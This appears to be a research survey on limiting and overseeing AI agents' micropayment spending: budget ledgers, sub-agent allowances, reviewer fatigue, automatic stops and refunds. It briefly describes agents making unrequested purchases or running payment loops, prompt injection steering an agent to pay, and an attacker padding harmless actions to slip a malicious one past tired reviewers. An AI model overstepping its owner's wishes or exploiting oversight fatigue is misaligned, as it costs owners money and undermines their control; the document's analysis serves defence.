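5. If the payment can no longer happen, the ledger releases the whole reservation.

At every moment,

settled payments + reservations ≤ limit

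so the total stays within the limit even if every outstanding payment settles for its maximum. In the opening example, whichever process asks first reserves $6, and the ledger refuses the other because only $4 is free.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, apply the same sequence to language-model tokens. Before each call, trusted software calculates a quote covering the request and the longest answer the model may give. It reserves that amount, sends the call, records the tokens used, and releases the rest. This works only if a call can't use more than its quote, so the software running the model has to enforce that limit. In x402, the signed amount serves as the limit.

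Reservation can make a budget look emptier than it is. Under "upto", an agent with $2 left that starts 20 calls at up to ten cents each has reserved all $2. The ledger then rejects another call, even if the 20 calls end up costing only four cents each, or 80 cents in total. Fixed-price payments don't have this problem, but it is severe for language-model calls. Khan found that reserving a cautious estimate of their cost typically set aside four to six times what they actually cost.

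### An unlocked counter and three disciplined ones

Khan's catalogue of budget overruns includes 11 cases involving work handed to several agents. Khan also built a small test of the race condition behind such cases, in which three sub-agents shared one budget and each tried to call a language model at the same time. In the Python versions and the split version, each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent. The disciplined versions required 31 thousandths of a cent to be available before each call started.

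| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, locked reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, locked reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

In the version without a lock, each sub-agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterward. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three calls went ahead.

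A lock lets only one process at a time change the counter. In the locked Python version, one sub-agent reserved 31 units, which left 29, too few for either of the others. If one of them had waited for the call to finish, 37 units would have been free, enough for it to go ahead. The locked Rust version worked the same way, but it spent only one unit because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt.

The split version gave each sub-agent a third of the budget. With 60 units, each share was 20, which prevented overspending but was too small for any sub-agent to start a call. With 100 units, each share was 33 and all three calls went through.

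Khan set the model to give predictable answers, so the 30 runs of each version were nearly identical. The runs show how the race works but do not measure how often it happens in practice. The unlocked version stayed within any budget of at least 69 units, the cost of all three calls, so a developer who tests with a budget that large could miss the fault.

Both locked versions kept to the budget as reliably as the split version. The split version's advantage is that Rust's compiler rejects code that uses the same budget twice, so a programmer can't forget the safeguard. All three of Khan's attempts to write the unlocked version in this style failed to compile. This protection covers only one running program, so agents on different machines still need a common ledger or separate shares of the budget.

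### A payment that was signed but never confirmed

Step 5 of the reservation procedure is the hardest, because the client often can't tell whether a payment can still happen. In an example from *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a travel company's agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply, and the company then pauses the agent. Neither the timeout nor the pause cancels the payment, which may still be waiting at the payment provider or may have gone through with only the reply lost.

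Zhu and Wang show how releasing the money too early leads to double spending. Suppose a budget covers two payments of equal size, and workers A and B may make one each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling software assumes that A has failed and returns A's money to the budget.
4. B receives that money and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

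The workers have made three payments from a budget for two. A longer timeout would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because the controlling software can't distinguish a delayed payment from one that never happened until it gets more evidence.

The protocol keeps the money reserved until there is proof that the payment settled or that it never can. If no proof arrives, the owner can write the amount off, but the agents can't spend it again. Every dollar of the original budget is in exactly one of six states. The amounts here show how a $100 budget might look partway through a task.

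| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available | An agent may spend it | $40 |
| In transit | On its way from one agent to another | $5 |
| Reserved | Set aside for a payment not yet sent | $3 |
| Quarantined | Tied to a payment whose outcome is unknown | $2 |
| Committed | Paid | $49 |
| Forfeited | Written off because the outcome never became clear | $1 |

The client can usually prove whether a fixed-price x402 payment went through once the authorization expires, which takes 65 seconds in the specification's example. It can look up the authorization's nonce on the blockchain. If the USDC contract has used the nonce, the payment went through, unless the client canceled the authorization. If the nonce is still unused in a confirmed block dated after the expiry time, the payment can never happen and the ledger can release the money. The client shouldn't rely on its own clock, which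 may be ahead of the blockchain's.

Waiting for that proof ties up little money. If an agent made 100 five-cent calls a minute and all the replies were lost, about $5.40 would be on hold before the oldest authorization expired. Payment channels can tie up money for much longer, because the ledger should count the whole deposit as reserved until the channel closes.

Nandi and colleagues also consider how an owner can get a reliable final total after stopping an agent. Their payment service records each payment in a journal before permitting it. When the owner stops the agent, the service blocks new journal entries and permissions, so the journal then contains every payment that has happened or could still happen. If it contains $40 of settled payments and 100 unresolved payments of five cents each, the final total will be between $40 and $45.

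They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove this property for a simplified model. The proof covers which payments happen but not their amounts, although an x402 signature fixes the amount or at least the maximum. In tests with a simulated payment provider, their service behaved as expected in all 864 generated sequences of events, including 96 in which the correct result was an unresolved payment.

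Tests with several workers at once revealed another race. Two status reports from the provider could reach the journal in the wrong order, so old information appeared to contradict new. The researchers fixed this by combining each status lookup with its journal update in one step. After that, none of the 84 tests with parallel workers produced a conflict.

### Giving part of a budget to a sub-agent

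If a coordinating agent with $100 gives a sub-agent $5, it has to reduce its own budget to $95. If it keeps the full $100 and tells the sub-agent to spend no more than $5, the two can spend $105. Likewise, a sub-agent that passes $2 of its $5 to another agent has to reduce its own budget to $3.

Some credentials for AI agents contain a dollar ceiling that can only go down as one agent passes the credential to another. Zhu and Wang point out that such a ceiling is not a balance. A coordinator could give copies of a $5 credential to ten sub-agents, and together they could spend $50 without any exceeding the ceiling. To protect the total, the software has to move money between balances instead of copying a permission.

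When money moves between machines in Zhu and Wang's protocol, the coordinator's ledger deducts the $5 before sending the transfer, and neither side can spend the money while it is in transit. Each transfer has an identifier, so a message that arrives twice adds the $5 only once. If no reply arrives, the coordinator can't simply take the money back, because the sub-agent may already have accepted it.

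A similar problem arises when a sub-agent seems to have crashed but may still be running. Before the coordinator reuses the sub-agent's money, the payment software has to start refusing new requests from that sub-agent. The protocol does this with a version number that goes up when the money is reassigned. Any payment the sub-agent has already sent stays charged to its budget until the outcome is known.

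Budgets can also grow when agents combine their work. Suppose two sub-agents pass their results to a reviewer, and both include a reference to the same $5. The reviewer has $5 to spend, but software that adds up the references would give it $10. The protocol prevents this by checking that the amounts come from different parts of the original budget.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with lost and repeated messages, crashes and late payments, and spending stayed within the budget in every test. The tests also detected a deliberately faulty version that returned money after a timeout. Zhu and Wang did not test a production system, and the guarantee holds only if agents cannot pay outside the protocol.

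Restarting a failed task can renew a budget, just as opening a new payment session can. Chen and colleagues prevent this by giving each part of a task its token budget only once, however often the agent tries again or makes a new plan. Interrupted work can draw on a recovery pool that is shared across the whole task and never refills. The agent also can't add new parts with their own budgets.

### Twenty sub-agents and an owner who meant to spend $100

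Suppose an owner wants to spend no more than $100 a day and has an agent with 20 sub-agents. If the wallet software allows each sub-agent $50 a day, together they can spend $1,000 a day without any of them exceeding its limit. If all 20 get stuck in a loop and each makes 100 five-cent calls a minute, they will spend $100 in one minute and $1,000 in ten.

The table compares ways to set the limits. It assumes that the coordinating agent makes no purchases itself.

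| Limits per day | Most that all 20 can spend | Most that one faulty sub-agent can spend | Can one sub-agent buy $12 of data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 each | $1,000 | $50 | Yes |
| One ledger with $100 | $100 | $100 | Yes, while money is left |
| $5 each | $100 | $5 | No |
| $4 each and a shared pool of $20 | $100 | $24 | Yes, if the pool has $8 left |
| $50 each and one ledger with $100 | $100 | $50 | Yes, while money is left |

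The trade-off is the same as for customers who share one agent's limit. With a single ledger, one faulty sub-agent can use up all the money, in this example in 20 minutes, while fixed shares may leave much of it unused. The shared pool is a compromise, but it needs its own ledger because several sub-agents may try to draw from it at once.

The number of sub-agents matters as well as their limits. If each sub-agent can spend $50 and no ledger tracks the total, a coordinator can keep spending all day by replacing each one that runs out. Fixed shares prevent this because each new sub-agent's money has to come from the existing $100.

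Fixed shares also keep working when the connection to the ledger fails, because each sub-agent can spend its own $5 without asking anyone. Under a single ledger, a sub-agent that can't reach it has to stop or risk spending money that another has already used. Zhu and Wang prove that no design can avoid this choice, because two groups of agents that lose contact can't both remain free to spend the same dollar without risking an overrun.

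### One agent with wallets on several rails

A payment rail is a system that moves money, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain. An agent might use several, with USDC on Base and on Solana, a deposit in an MPP channel, and a company card. If each of these four has a limit of $50 a day, the agent can spend $200 a day. A contract on Base can't check the agent's spending on Solana, and the card company has no record of either.

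*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from ChainIT promoting its own system, describes one control for all of these rails. Before a payment, the system reserves the amount from a common budget and issues a single-use credential for that exact transaction. The software that connects to each rail must block any payment without such a credential. This is the same reservation procedure, with one ledger for bank transfers, cards and stablecoins.

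The total is reliable only if the agent has no other way to pay. A forgotten card or a second private key would let it spend money that the ledger never counts. Nandi and colleagues describe two payment histories with identical reports, although one includes a payment made outside the service, so no rule that uses only those reports can tell them apart. The owner can compare the ledger with card statements and the wallets' blockchain transfers, but that finds an extra payment only after the money has gone, and only in accounts the owner knows about.

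The ledger also has to count everything the owner wants to limit. In an earlier round of Heng's TeamBench experiment, the control tracked a number inside the task while the teams were overusing shell commands. The control made no difference to how often the teams passed. Similarly, a ledger that adds up only x402 payments could miss a language-model bill larger than the agent's total spending on data.

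A single total is less exact when payments are in different currencies. Zhu and Wang keep a separate balance for each unit and allow conversion only under an authorized rule. With a $100 limit across dollars and euros, the ledger needs an exchange rate when it reserves the money. If a €20 card payment settles two days later at a worse rate, the total can exceed $100, so the ledger should reserve slightly more than the payment's value at the current rate.

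An owner can avoid the common ledger by splitting the money between wallets and channels. With $25 on Base, $15 on Solana, $10 in the MPP channel and no card, the agent can spend at most $50 if nothing refills the wallets. The agent may run out of money on Base while $15 is unused on Solana, and the owner would have to approve or automate a transfer to move it.

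## What people can review when payments take seconds

If an agent makes 100 five-cent payments a minute and a person needs ten seconds to judge each one, one person can review six a minute, and reviewing them all would take 17 people. At $30 an hour, each review would cost about eight cents, more than the payment itself.

Ten seconds is a realistic figure for one approval decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The group that decided on all 18 actions spent 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per decision. A second group decided on only the ten actions that a model had flagged, and took twelve seconds per decision.

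So a person has to approve something larger than a single payment. In *x402 Micropayments for AI Agents*, a developer's account of selling AI services through x402, Tiamat gives the example of an agent that makes 50 calls a minute at half a cent each, and proposes that the owner approve a session instead. The session would have a $2 budget, a ten-cent cap per call, a list of sellers and a four-hour expiry. One approval would then cover up to 400 of those calls.

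### How people handle repeated prompts

The best data on repeated approvals come from coding agents, which ask for permission before they run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

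Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer reviewing six payments a minute would reach 50 prompts in just over eight minutes.

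Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own money may do better. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files to problems with user review. In 80 of them, the software was approving actions automatically.

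Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled what such fatigue does to safety. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews. After n reviews, the chance of catching one is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C))

With C at 25, the reviewer catches only one in five dangerous actions after 65 reviews, or about eleven minutes at six reviews a minute. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% got through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so these percentages are weak evidence of how real people would perform.

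In the same model, an attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue. If the software sends 88% of harmless actions for review, an attacker who puts 50 harmless actions ahead of one malicious action gets the malicious one approved 40% of the time. A dishonest seller could produce harmless payment requests very cheaply.

### A threshold on the total

A common compromise is to require a person's approval only for payments above a threshold. Halborn, a security firm, includes this in its list of controls for agent micropayments. But the threshold has the same weakness as a per-transaction cap. If every payment is five cents, either all of them need approval or none do.

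A threshold on the running total limits losses from payments that each stay below the per-transaction cap. Payments pause when the next one would take the total past, say, $20, and the total resets only when a person approves. European rules for contactless cards work in a similar way.

Lower approval thresholds take up more of a reviewer's attention. An agent that legitimately spends $300 an hour needs 15 approvals an hour if a person must approve every $20 of spending, or three if the threshold is $100. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a separate budget, alongside money and risk.

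Each approval also has to give the agent a new allowance. In a business-payments example from Blackburn and colleagues, a person's approval covers one transaction and leaves the agent's standing authority unchanged. That is sensible for $4,000 payments. With five-cent payments, every payment past the threshold would go to the owner separately, and the agent would be back to six payments a minute.

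A prompt about the total also gives the owner more information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), people are essentially guessing when a prompt asks "Allow this action?" without context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, an owner has no obvious reason to refuse "Pay $0.05 for a company report?" each time it appears, but can see from "400 payments to the same seller in four minutes" that the agent may be stuck in a loop.

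### What each form of review lets through

The table shows how six forms of review apply to the weekend example. In that example, the wallet refills itself, there is no other limit on the total, and nobody is available until Monday at 09:00.

| Form of review | When it acts | Paid out by Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of payments above $1 | Never | $19,200 |
| Approval when the running total would pass $20 | After 4 minutes | $20 |
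| Approval of new sellers | Never, because the owner already approved this one | $19,200 |
| Alert at $40, while payments continue | After 8 minutes, but nobody reads it | $19,200 |
| Automatic stop after 50 payments within a minute | After 30 seconds | $2.50 |
| Inspection on Monday morning | After the money has gone | $19,200 |

Requiring a person to approve each new seller can stop an agent from paying an unknown seller, but not from paying an approved one in a loop. The person can usually keep up, because the number of requests depends on how many sellers the agent uses. Judging a new seller may be hard, because the seller writes its own description. Halborn recommends limits for each recipient, especially new ones. If a new seller can receive at most $1 on its first day, a mistaken approval loses at most $1 that day.

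An alert triggered when spending reaches a set percentage of the budget is more useful for slow losses than fast ones. With a $50 daily limit and an alert at 80%, a loop that spends $5 a minute gives the owner two minutes to respond before it reaches the limit. A fault that wastes $2.50 an hour triggers the alert after 16 hours and gives the owner another four hours to respond.

Automatic stops triggered by the payment rate, which Halborn calls velocity checks, act fastest but miss slow faults. A loop that makes 40 payments a minute stays below the table's threshold of 50, yet it costs $120 an hour, or $7,680 over the weekend. The stop also has to last until a person restarts the agent. If payments resume at the start of each minute, the agent can still spend $9,600 by Monday. The rule is useless for an agent that normally makes 100 payments a minute, because a loop at that speed looks like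 ordinary work.

Inspection afterward can at least prevent a second day of losses. A $50 day contains 1,000 five-cent payments, and at ten seconds each, checking them all would take almost three hours. A random sample is quicker. If a share f of the payments is bad, and the reviewer recognizes a bad one on sight, the chance of finding at least one among n is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of payments are bad, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one bad payment, and the check takes just over three minutes. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 payments and about ten minutes. Adding up the day's spending by seller may well work better for catching loops, in which an agent pays the same seller repeatedly, because a seller with 900 payments stands out immediately. A seller that took only a dollar is easy to miss in these totals.

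### More than a million small card charges

Few people contest small charges, even when the charges are listed on their statements. In March 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued API Trade, 15 other companies and their unknown operators over charges on strangers' cards. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), the charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, and the operators generally charged each card only once. The operators had taken in over $10 million since at least 2006.

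The FTC's *Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010) puts the number of cards charged at more than 1.3 million. The average charge was therefore close to $8, so most of the money cannot have come from 20-cent charges. The FTC alleged that the operators kept each charge under $10 so that neither cardholders nor the card companies' fraud detection would notice. Cardholders who called the number on their statement found it disconnected or reached a recording, and nobody called them back.

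According to the complaint, the "vast majority" of cardholders did not notice the charges, misunderstood them, or did not formally contest them. The FTC had received just over 1,000 complaints, or about one for every 1,300 cards.

More exact figures are available, but they are less certain. Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies*, a news agency story, reports that about 94% of the charges went uncontested and that people noticed only 78,724 of them. It also gives a slightly different total of $9.5 million from 1.35 million cards. *Stealing $10 Million, 20 cents at a time* (garwarner, 2010) puts the undisputed share at 90%. Neither percentage appears in the complaint, the memorandum or the FTC's press release. The court froze the companies' assets while the case was pending. According to the press release, a complaint is not a finding that anyone broke the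 law.

If the 94% figure is right, about one victim in 17 contested the charge. That is a higher rate than the one in 50 assumed in the earlier example of a directory that removes sellers after complaints, but these victims were looking at a charge from a company they had never dealt with. An agent's owner would have to spot a bad one-dollar payment among hundreds that the agent signed itself.

A threshold on each cardholder's running total wouldn't have helped either, because most cards carried a single charge. The pattern was visible only across accounts. According to Computerwoche, one payment processor, First Data, held 110 of the 116 fake merchant accounts that the FTC uncovered. Under x402, a large facilitator can similarly compare payments from thousands of wallets to one seller, while each wallet owner has only their own records.

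### What automatic stops cost

If a stop triggers by mistake at 02:00 and the owner starts work at 09:00, the agent loses seven hours.

Published error rates for payment stops are hard to find, but Anthropic measured error rates for the automatic check in its coding agent. A fast first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. Adding a slower second check for whatever the filter flagged reduced this to 0.4%. But among 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

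If a check on each payment had the same 0.4% error rate, an agent making 100 payments a minute would trigger a false alarm every two and a half minutes. If each alarm halted the agent until a person arrived five minutes later, the agent would be idle two thirds of the time.

Anthropic avoids this by refusing the action and letting the agent try another way. The software refers the decision to a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The paying agent would reach 20 refusals from false alarms alone in about 50 minutes. Checking the payment rate over each full minute involves far fewer decisions, so the same error rate would produce a false alarm only about every four hours.

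Harder cases produce more mistakes. On Turan's 125 test actions, which included many ambiguous and disguised ones, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by flagging almost every safe one too. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), language models that stood in for human approvers refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though the figure was about 2% without a flaw in the test material.

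Halborn advises companies to track false alarms and how often people override the controls. Overrides matter because an owner who restarts the agent after every stop without checking why it stopped is clicking through prompts again.

### Is approving a budget enough?

The main argument against advance approval is that the owner decides before knowing what the agent will buy. An agent can also do more than its owner wanted without exceeding its permissions, as several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported.

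Yan's study shows that people find it hard to decide in advance. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and 31 of 35 people chose "ask" for spending money. They therefore still had to decide on each purchase, and they often approved purchases that went beyond the task.

| Unrequested purchase | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
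|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |

Across all seven actions that went beyond the task, the group with rules had a block rate 20 percentage points lower than the group that had to approve every action. Participants reported high control in every group, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how often people block such actions. This comparison is weaker because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. The study shows that "ask" is a weak rule, but it doesn't test a budget, because participants couldn't set a dollar limit.

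Supporters of advance approval can answer that approving a budget is one of the few decisions a person has time to think about. People seem to examine larger proposals more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of that gap may exist only because plans need more revision than commands do. But a plan to buy price data on 40 companies from a named seller, for at most $6, gives the owner a purpose, a seller and a maximum to judge, and none of the individual five-cent requests contains all three.

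Much of the disagreement is about what an owner needs to control. A hard budget limits the loss even if nobody looks at a payment, but it doesn't ensure that the money buys anything useful. An agent with $50 a day can waste all of it every day, or $1,500 in a 30-day month, without exceeding its budget. For one owner with a small prepaid wallet, approving the budget in advance is probably adequate if somebody also checks the results. A company that gives 200 agents the same budget has approved $10,000 a day, and at that scale it needs to know what the money buys.

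Advance approval also depends on who can change the budget later. Under *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, a person must authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions. When several policies cover a payment, the most permissive one applies. If an owner hurriedly approves a loose temporary policy, it therefore overrides every stricter policy covering the same payment until it expires.

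## Whether money spent in error can be recovered

Suppose an owner finds that an agent has made 10,000 useless payments of five cents each. The owner stops the agent, then tries to get the $500 back.

Buyers are unlikely to recover money spent in error. According to Coinbase, payments under x402's "exact" and "upto" schemes are irreversible once they settle, and there are no chargebacks. A seller that wants to give a refund has to look up the payer's address and send a separate transfer. Coinbase says this protects sellers from fraudulent reversals but leaves buyers responsible for choosing whom to pay. Its Bazaar directory is of limited help, because a listing doesn't indicate whether the service works or returns correct answers.

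### Refunds in the protocols

x402's *Payment Schemes* lists three ways to pay: "exact", "upto" and batch settlement. In all three, the buyer's signature and the seller's own accounts determine what the seller can collect, as Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) point out in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*. None of the three has a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. The rival protocol MPP has no dedicated refund procedure either. According to MPP's *Refunds*, a server that wants to refund a single charge sends the money back directly.

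x402's documentation index lists no extension for refunds, but it does list one for signed offers and receipts, which a buyer can use as evidence in a dispute. That extension doesn't provide anyone to decide the dispute. In the case of the runaway agent, the receipts would also support the seller's case, since they would show that it delivered 10,000 times. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force would link the record of each refund to the payment it reverses, which would help with bookkeeping but wouldn't require sellers to give refunds.

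One refundable x402 scheme, "auth-capture", is already in use, although it isn't among the three listed. Coinbase's *Accept x402 payments* describes business checkouts that use it. The agent's payment puts USDC in escrow, Coinbase captures it for the seller, and the seller can later refund all or part of it. Coinbase starts the capture as soon as it receives the authorization, so Friday's payments would normally have left escrow by Monday, and the owner would again depend on the seller for a refund.

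### Compared with a card or a monthly bill

| | x402 "exact" payment | Card payment | API bill paid afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the money when the owner notices | The seller | Usually the seller | The owner, if the bill is still unpaid |
| Who can undo the charge | The seller | The seller, or the card issuer through a chargeback | The provider |
| What the owner needs | The seller's agreement | A recognized reason, such as fraud or non-delivery | The provider's agreement |

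In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank takes the money back through the card network. Spark's *Dispute Resolution Without Chargebacks*, a vendor's page, cites Mastercard for a 2025 total of 261 million disputes, which cost merchants $33.79 billion. That is about $129 per dispute, the value of roughly 2,600 five-cent payments. More than 45% of these losses or disputes (the page's wording is unclear) came from customers contesting legitimate purchases, which helps explain why sellers like payments that can't be reversed.

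A chargeback may not help the owner of a runaway agent, because the agent had permission to pay and the seller delivered what the agent asked for. The owner may have a better chance with a postpaid bill, because the provider can waive a charge it hasn't collected and may want to keep the customer. However, the provider usually has no duty to waive the charge if its service worked.

### When the issuer can freeze the money

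Circle can block an address in the USDC contract, which stops it from sending or receiving the token. Under its published policy, Circle does this to protect the USDC network from a security threat or to comply with the law, for example after a court order. Once its rules take effect, the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, will require issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens.

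A freeze is most useful when a large stolen sum is at one address. The agent's $500 may be spread over 100 sellers, most of them honest, and freezing their addresses would also lock up money from other customers. Getting a court order would probably cost more than $500, and the freeze alone wouldn't return anything. A dishonest seller could also exchange its USDC for another token before the agent's owner noticed.

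The argument for a freeze is stronger if one dishonest seller takes a dollar from each of 10,000 wallets, because a single address may then hold $10,000. But someone first has to connect thousands of one-dollar complaints, and the owners may not complain.

### Escrow and the question of delivery

Coinbase and Shopify built an escrow contract for ordinary online shopping, where an item can sell out after the customer has paid. A service called the operator moves the money. Base's *Commerce Payments Protocol* describes six operations.

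| Operation | Where the money goes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | From the payer into escrow | Operator, with the payer's signature |
| Capture | From escrow to the seller | Operator |
| Charge | Through escrow to the seller in one step | Operator, with the payer's signature |
| Void | From escrow back to the payer | Operator |
| Reclaim | From escrow back to the payer | Payer, but only after the authorization expires |
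| Refund | Back to the payer after capture | Operator, before a deadline |

Like an x402 facilitator, the operator can't change the recipient or raise the amount. Base says users' safety shouldn't depend on trusting an operator. But the operator decides when to capture the payment, which moves the money out of escrow. Mohammadkhani and colleagues note that if the operator captures without delivery, the buyer has to rely on a refund or a challenge.

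The deadlines are also long for a purchase that takes a second. By default, one of Coinbase's payment services allows seven days for a capture and 30 days for a refund. After the capture deadline, the service blocks the capture, but someone still has to void the payment.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues, who work for the blockchain company XDC AI, propose rules for deciding when a seller has delivered. For each type of purchase, their protocol specifies whose word triggers the capture, what evidence that party provides, and how long the buyer has to object. It also requires the seller to deliver early enough for the capture to go through before the buyer can reclaim the money. The safety margin is

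M = T_s + T_i + T_f + δ

where T_s is the time the operator needs to submit the capture, T_i the wait for a block, T_f the time until the block is final, and δ the possible clock error. If these are 30, 10, 15 and 5 seconds, the seller has to deliver at least a minute before the escrow expires. The researchers have not yet measured a working version. They intend it for purchases such as flights and repairs, and consider instant, final payment the right design for data and other metered services.

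Some agents already use escrow for x402 payments. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, which *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines, the buyer pays into a shared contract, which later pays the provider, minus fees for the platform and an evaluator. A five-cent payment leaves little money for an evaluator's fee, since even a ten-second human review costs more than the payment. Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) proposes another escrow contract with mediated disputes, but a human mediator would be just as expensive.

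### How A402 ties payment to the work

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *A402* to release the payment and the result together, without anyone judging each delivery. The seller's service runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading or changing the program. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program is running. A second protected program, the vault, acts for the buyer.

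The buyer first locks money in a payment channel on the blockchain. Each request then works as follows:

1. The vault sets aside the price in the channel and sends the request to the seller. If no valid reply arrives in time, the vault releases the money.
2. The seller's protected program does the work and picks a random secret number, t. It encrypts the result with t.
3. The program sends the vault the encrypted result and an incomplete payment signature, which becomes valid only with t. It also sends T = t·G, where G is a public point on an elliptic curve. The vault can use T to check the incomplete signature, but can't feasibly calculate t from it.
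4. The vault checks the incomplete signature and signs a conditional payment.
5. The seller reveals t. The vault decrypts the result, credits the seller, and passes the result to the buyer.
6. If the vault doesn't confirm receipt of t, the seller can complete the signature and collect through the blockchain. That also reveals t, so the vault can still decrypt the result.

The last step works because of simple arithmetic. In the type of signature A402 uses, the completed signature contains a number s, the incomplete one contains ŝ, and

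s = ŝ + t, so t = s − ŝ

If ŝ is 41 and t is 7, the seller has to publish 48 to get paid, and the vault subtracts 41 to recover 7. Real signatures use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, but the subtraction is the same.

A prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second, with an average response time of 0.34 to 0.37 seconds, including 0.2 seconds of simulated work. All the off-chain parts ran on one 192-core server, with simulated clients, an artificial network delay of 10 milliseconds per link, and 100 channels that already held enough money. The test shows that the protocol adds little delay, but it doesn't show how the protocol performs with real services across the internet.

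The paper puts the cost of 100 x402 payments at $95.02 and of an A402 channel at $3.35, but it assumes that every x402 payment is a transaction on Ethereum's expensive main network. Through Coinbase's facilitator on Base, those 100 payments would cost the seller at most ten cents. A402 would also be cheaper on Base, so the paper's figures are of little use for estimating the savings there.

A402's guarantee rests on the assumptions that the hardware's protected environment works and that the manufacturer's proof system is sound. It does not cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Every seller also needs suitable hardware and a program that the vault recognizes. "Correctly executed" means only that the approved program ran, so the buyer still pays if the program returns wrong data from a faulty database.

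A402 also doesn't help an agent that needed a report once and bought it 10,000 times. Each exchange is correct, so the seller earns all $500, of which $499.95 was wasted. A402 could also speed up the loss. One channel handles one request at a time, and at 0.35 seconds each, 10,000 requests take just under an hour. A client that waits about a second for each x402 settlement would take almost three hours. The deposit in the channel still limits how much the agent can spend, as in the other channel schemes.

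### Who bears the loss in law

Refund rules mostly depend on whether the payer authorized the payment. They are hard to apply to a payment loop because the owner authorized the agent but didn't want the payments. Zhang and colleagues list misuse under valid authorization among the main unsolved problems of payments between agents.

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorized under the regulation if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. According to the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who gives another person the means to pay is fully liable for that person's transfers, even if they exceed the authority given, until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized.

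The commentary's examples are family members and co-workers, and how it applies to software is unsettled. The owner would bear the loss whether a court treated the agent like a co-worker or as the owner's tool, because in the second case the owner would have started the transfers personally. The owner's claim is much stronger if a thief steals the wallet's key, because the thief has no authority. Prompt injection falls in between, because an attacker wrote the instruction but the authorized agent signed the payment.

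When Regulation E applies, the bank typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary finding, with possible extensions, and 45 days to finish its investigation, according to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026). Whether the regulation covers stablecoin wallets is unsettled. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed an interpretation that would have extended it to many stablecoin accounts, but the bureau withdrew the proposal that May. Company wallets are not covered in any case, because the regulation protects only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

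In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it. The payment provider must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the payment method doesn't necessarily prove consent. The agent's owner could argue that permission to buy company reports didn't cover 10,000 copies of the same one. The provider could reply that the owner had agreed to let the agent sign and that every payment was within the limits. The directive lets the payer and provider agree on how the payer gives consent, so the outcome may well depend on the wallet's contract.

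These rights require a payment provider that the directive covers. The European Banking Authority said in June 2025 that some stablecoin transfers by crypto companies for their customers count as payment services, so the directive may cover a hosted wallet. An owner who holds the only key to a wallet has no provider to ask for a refund. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) says that the EU's crypto-asset rules would require a license for platforms that host agents' wallets. But a license doesn't determine who pays for an agent's mistake, and the paper describes liability for such losses as hard to establish.

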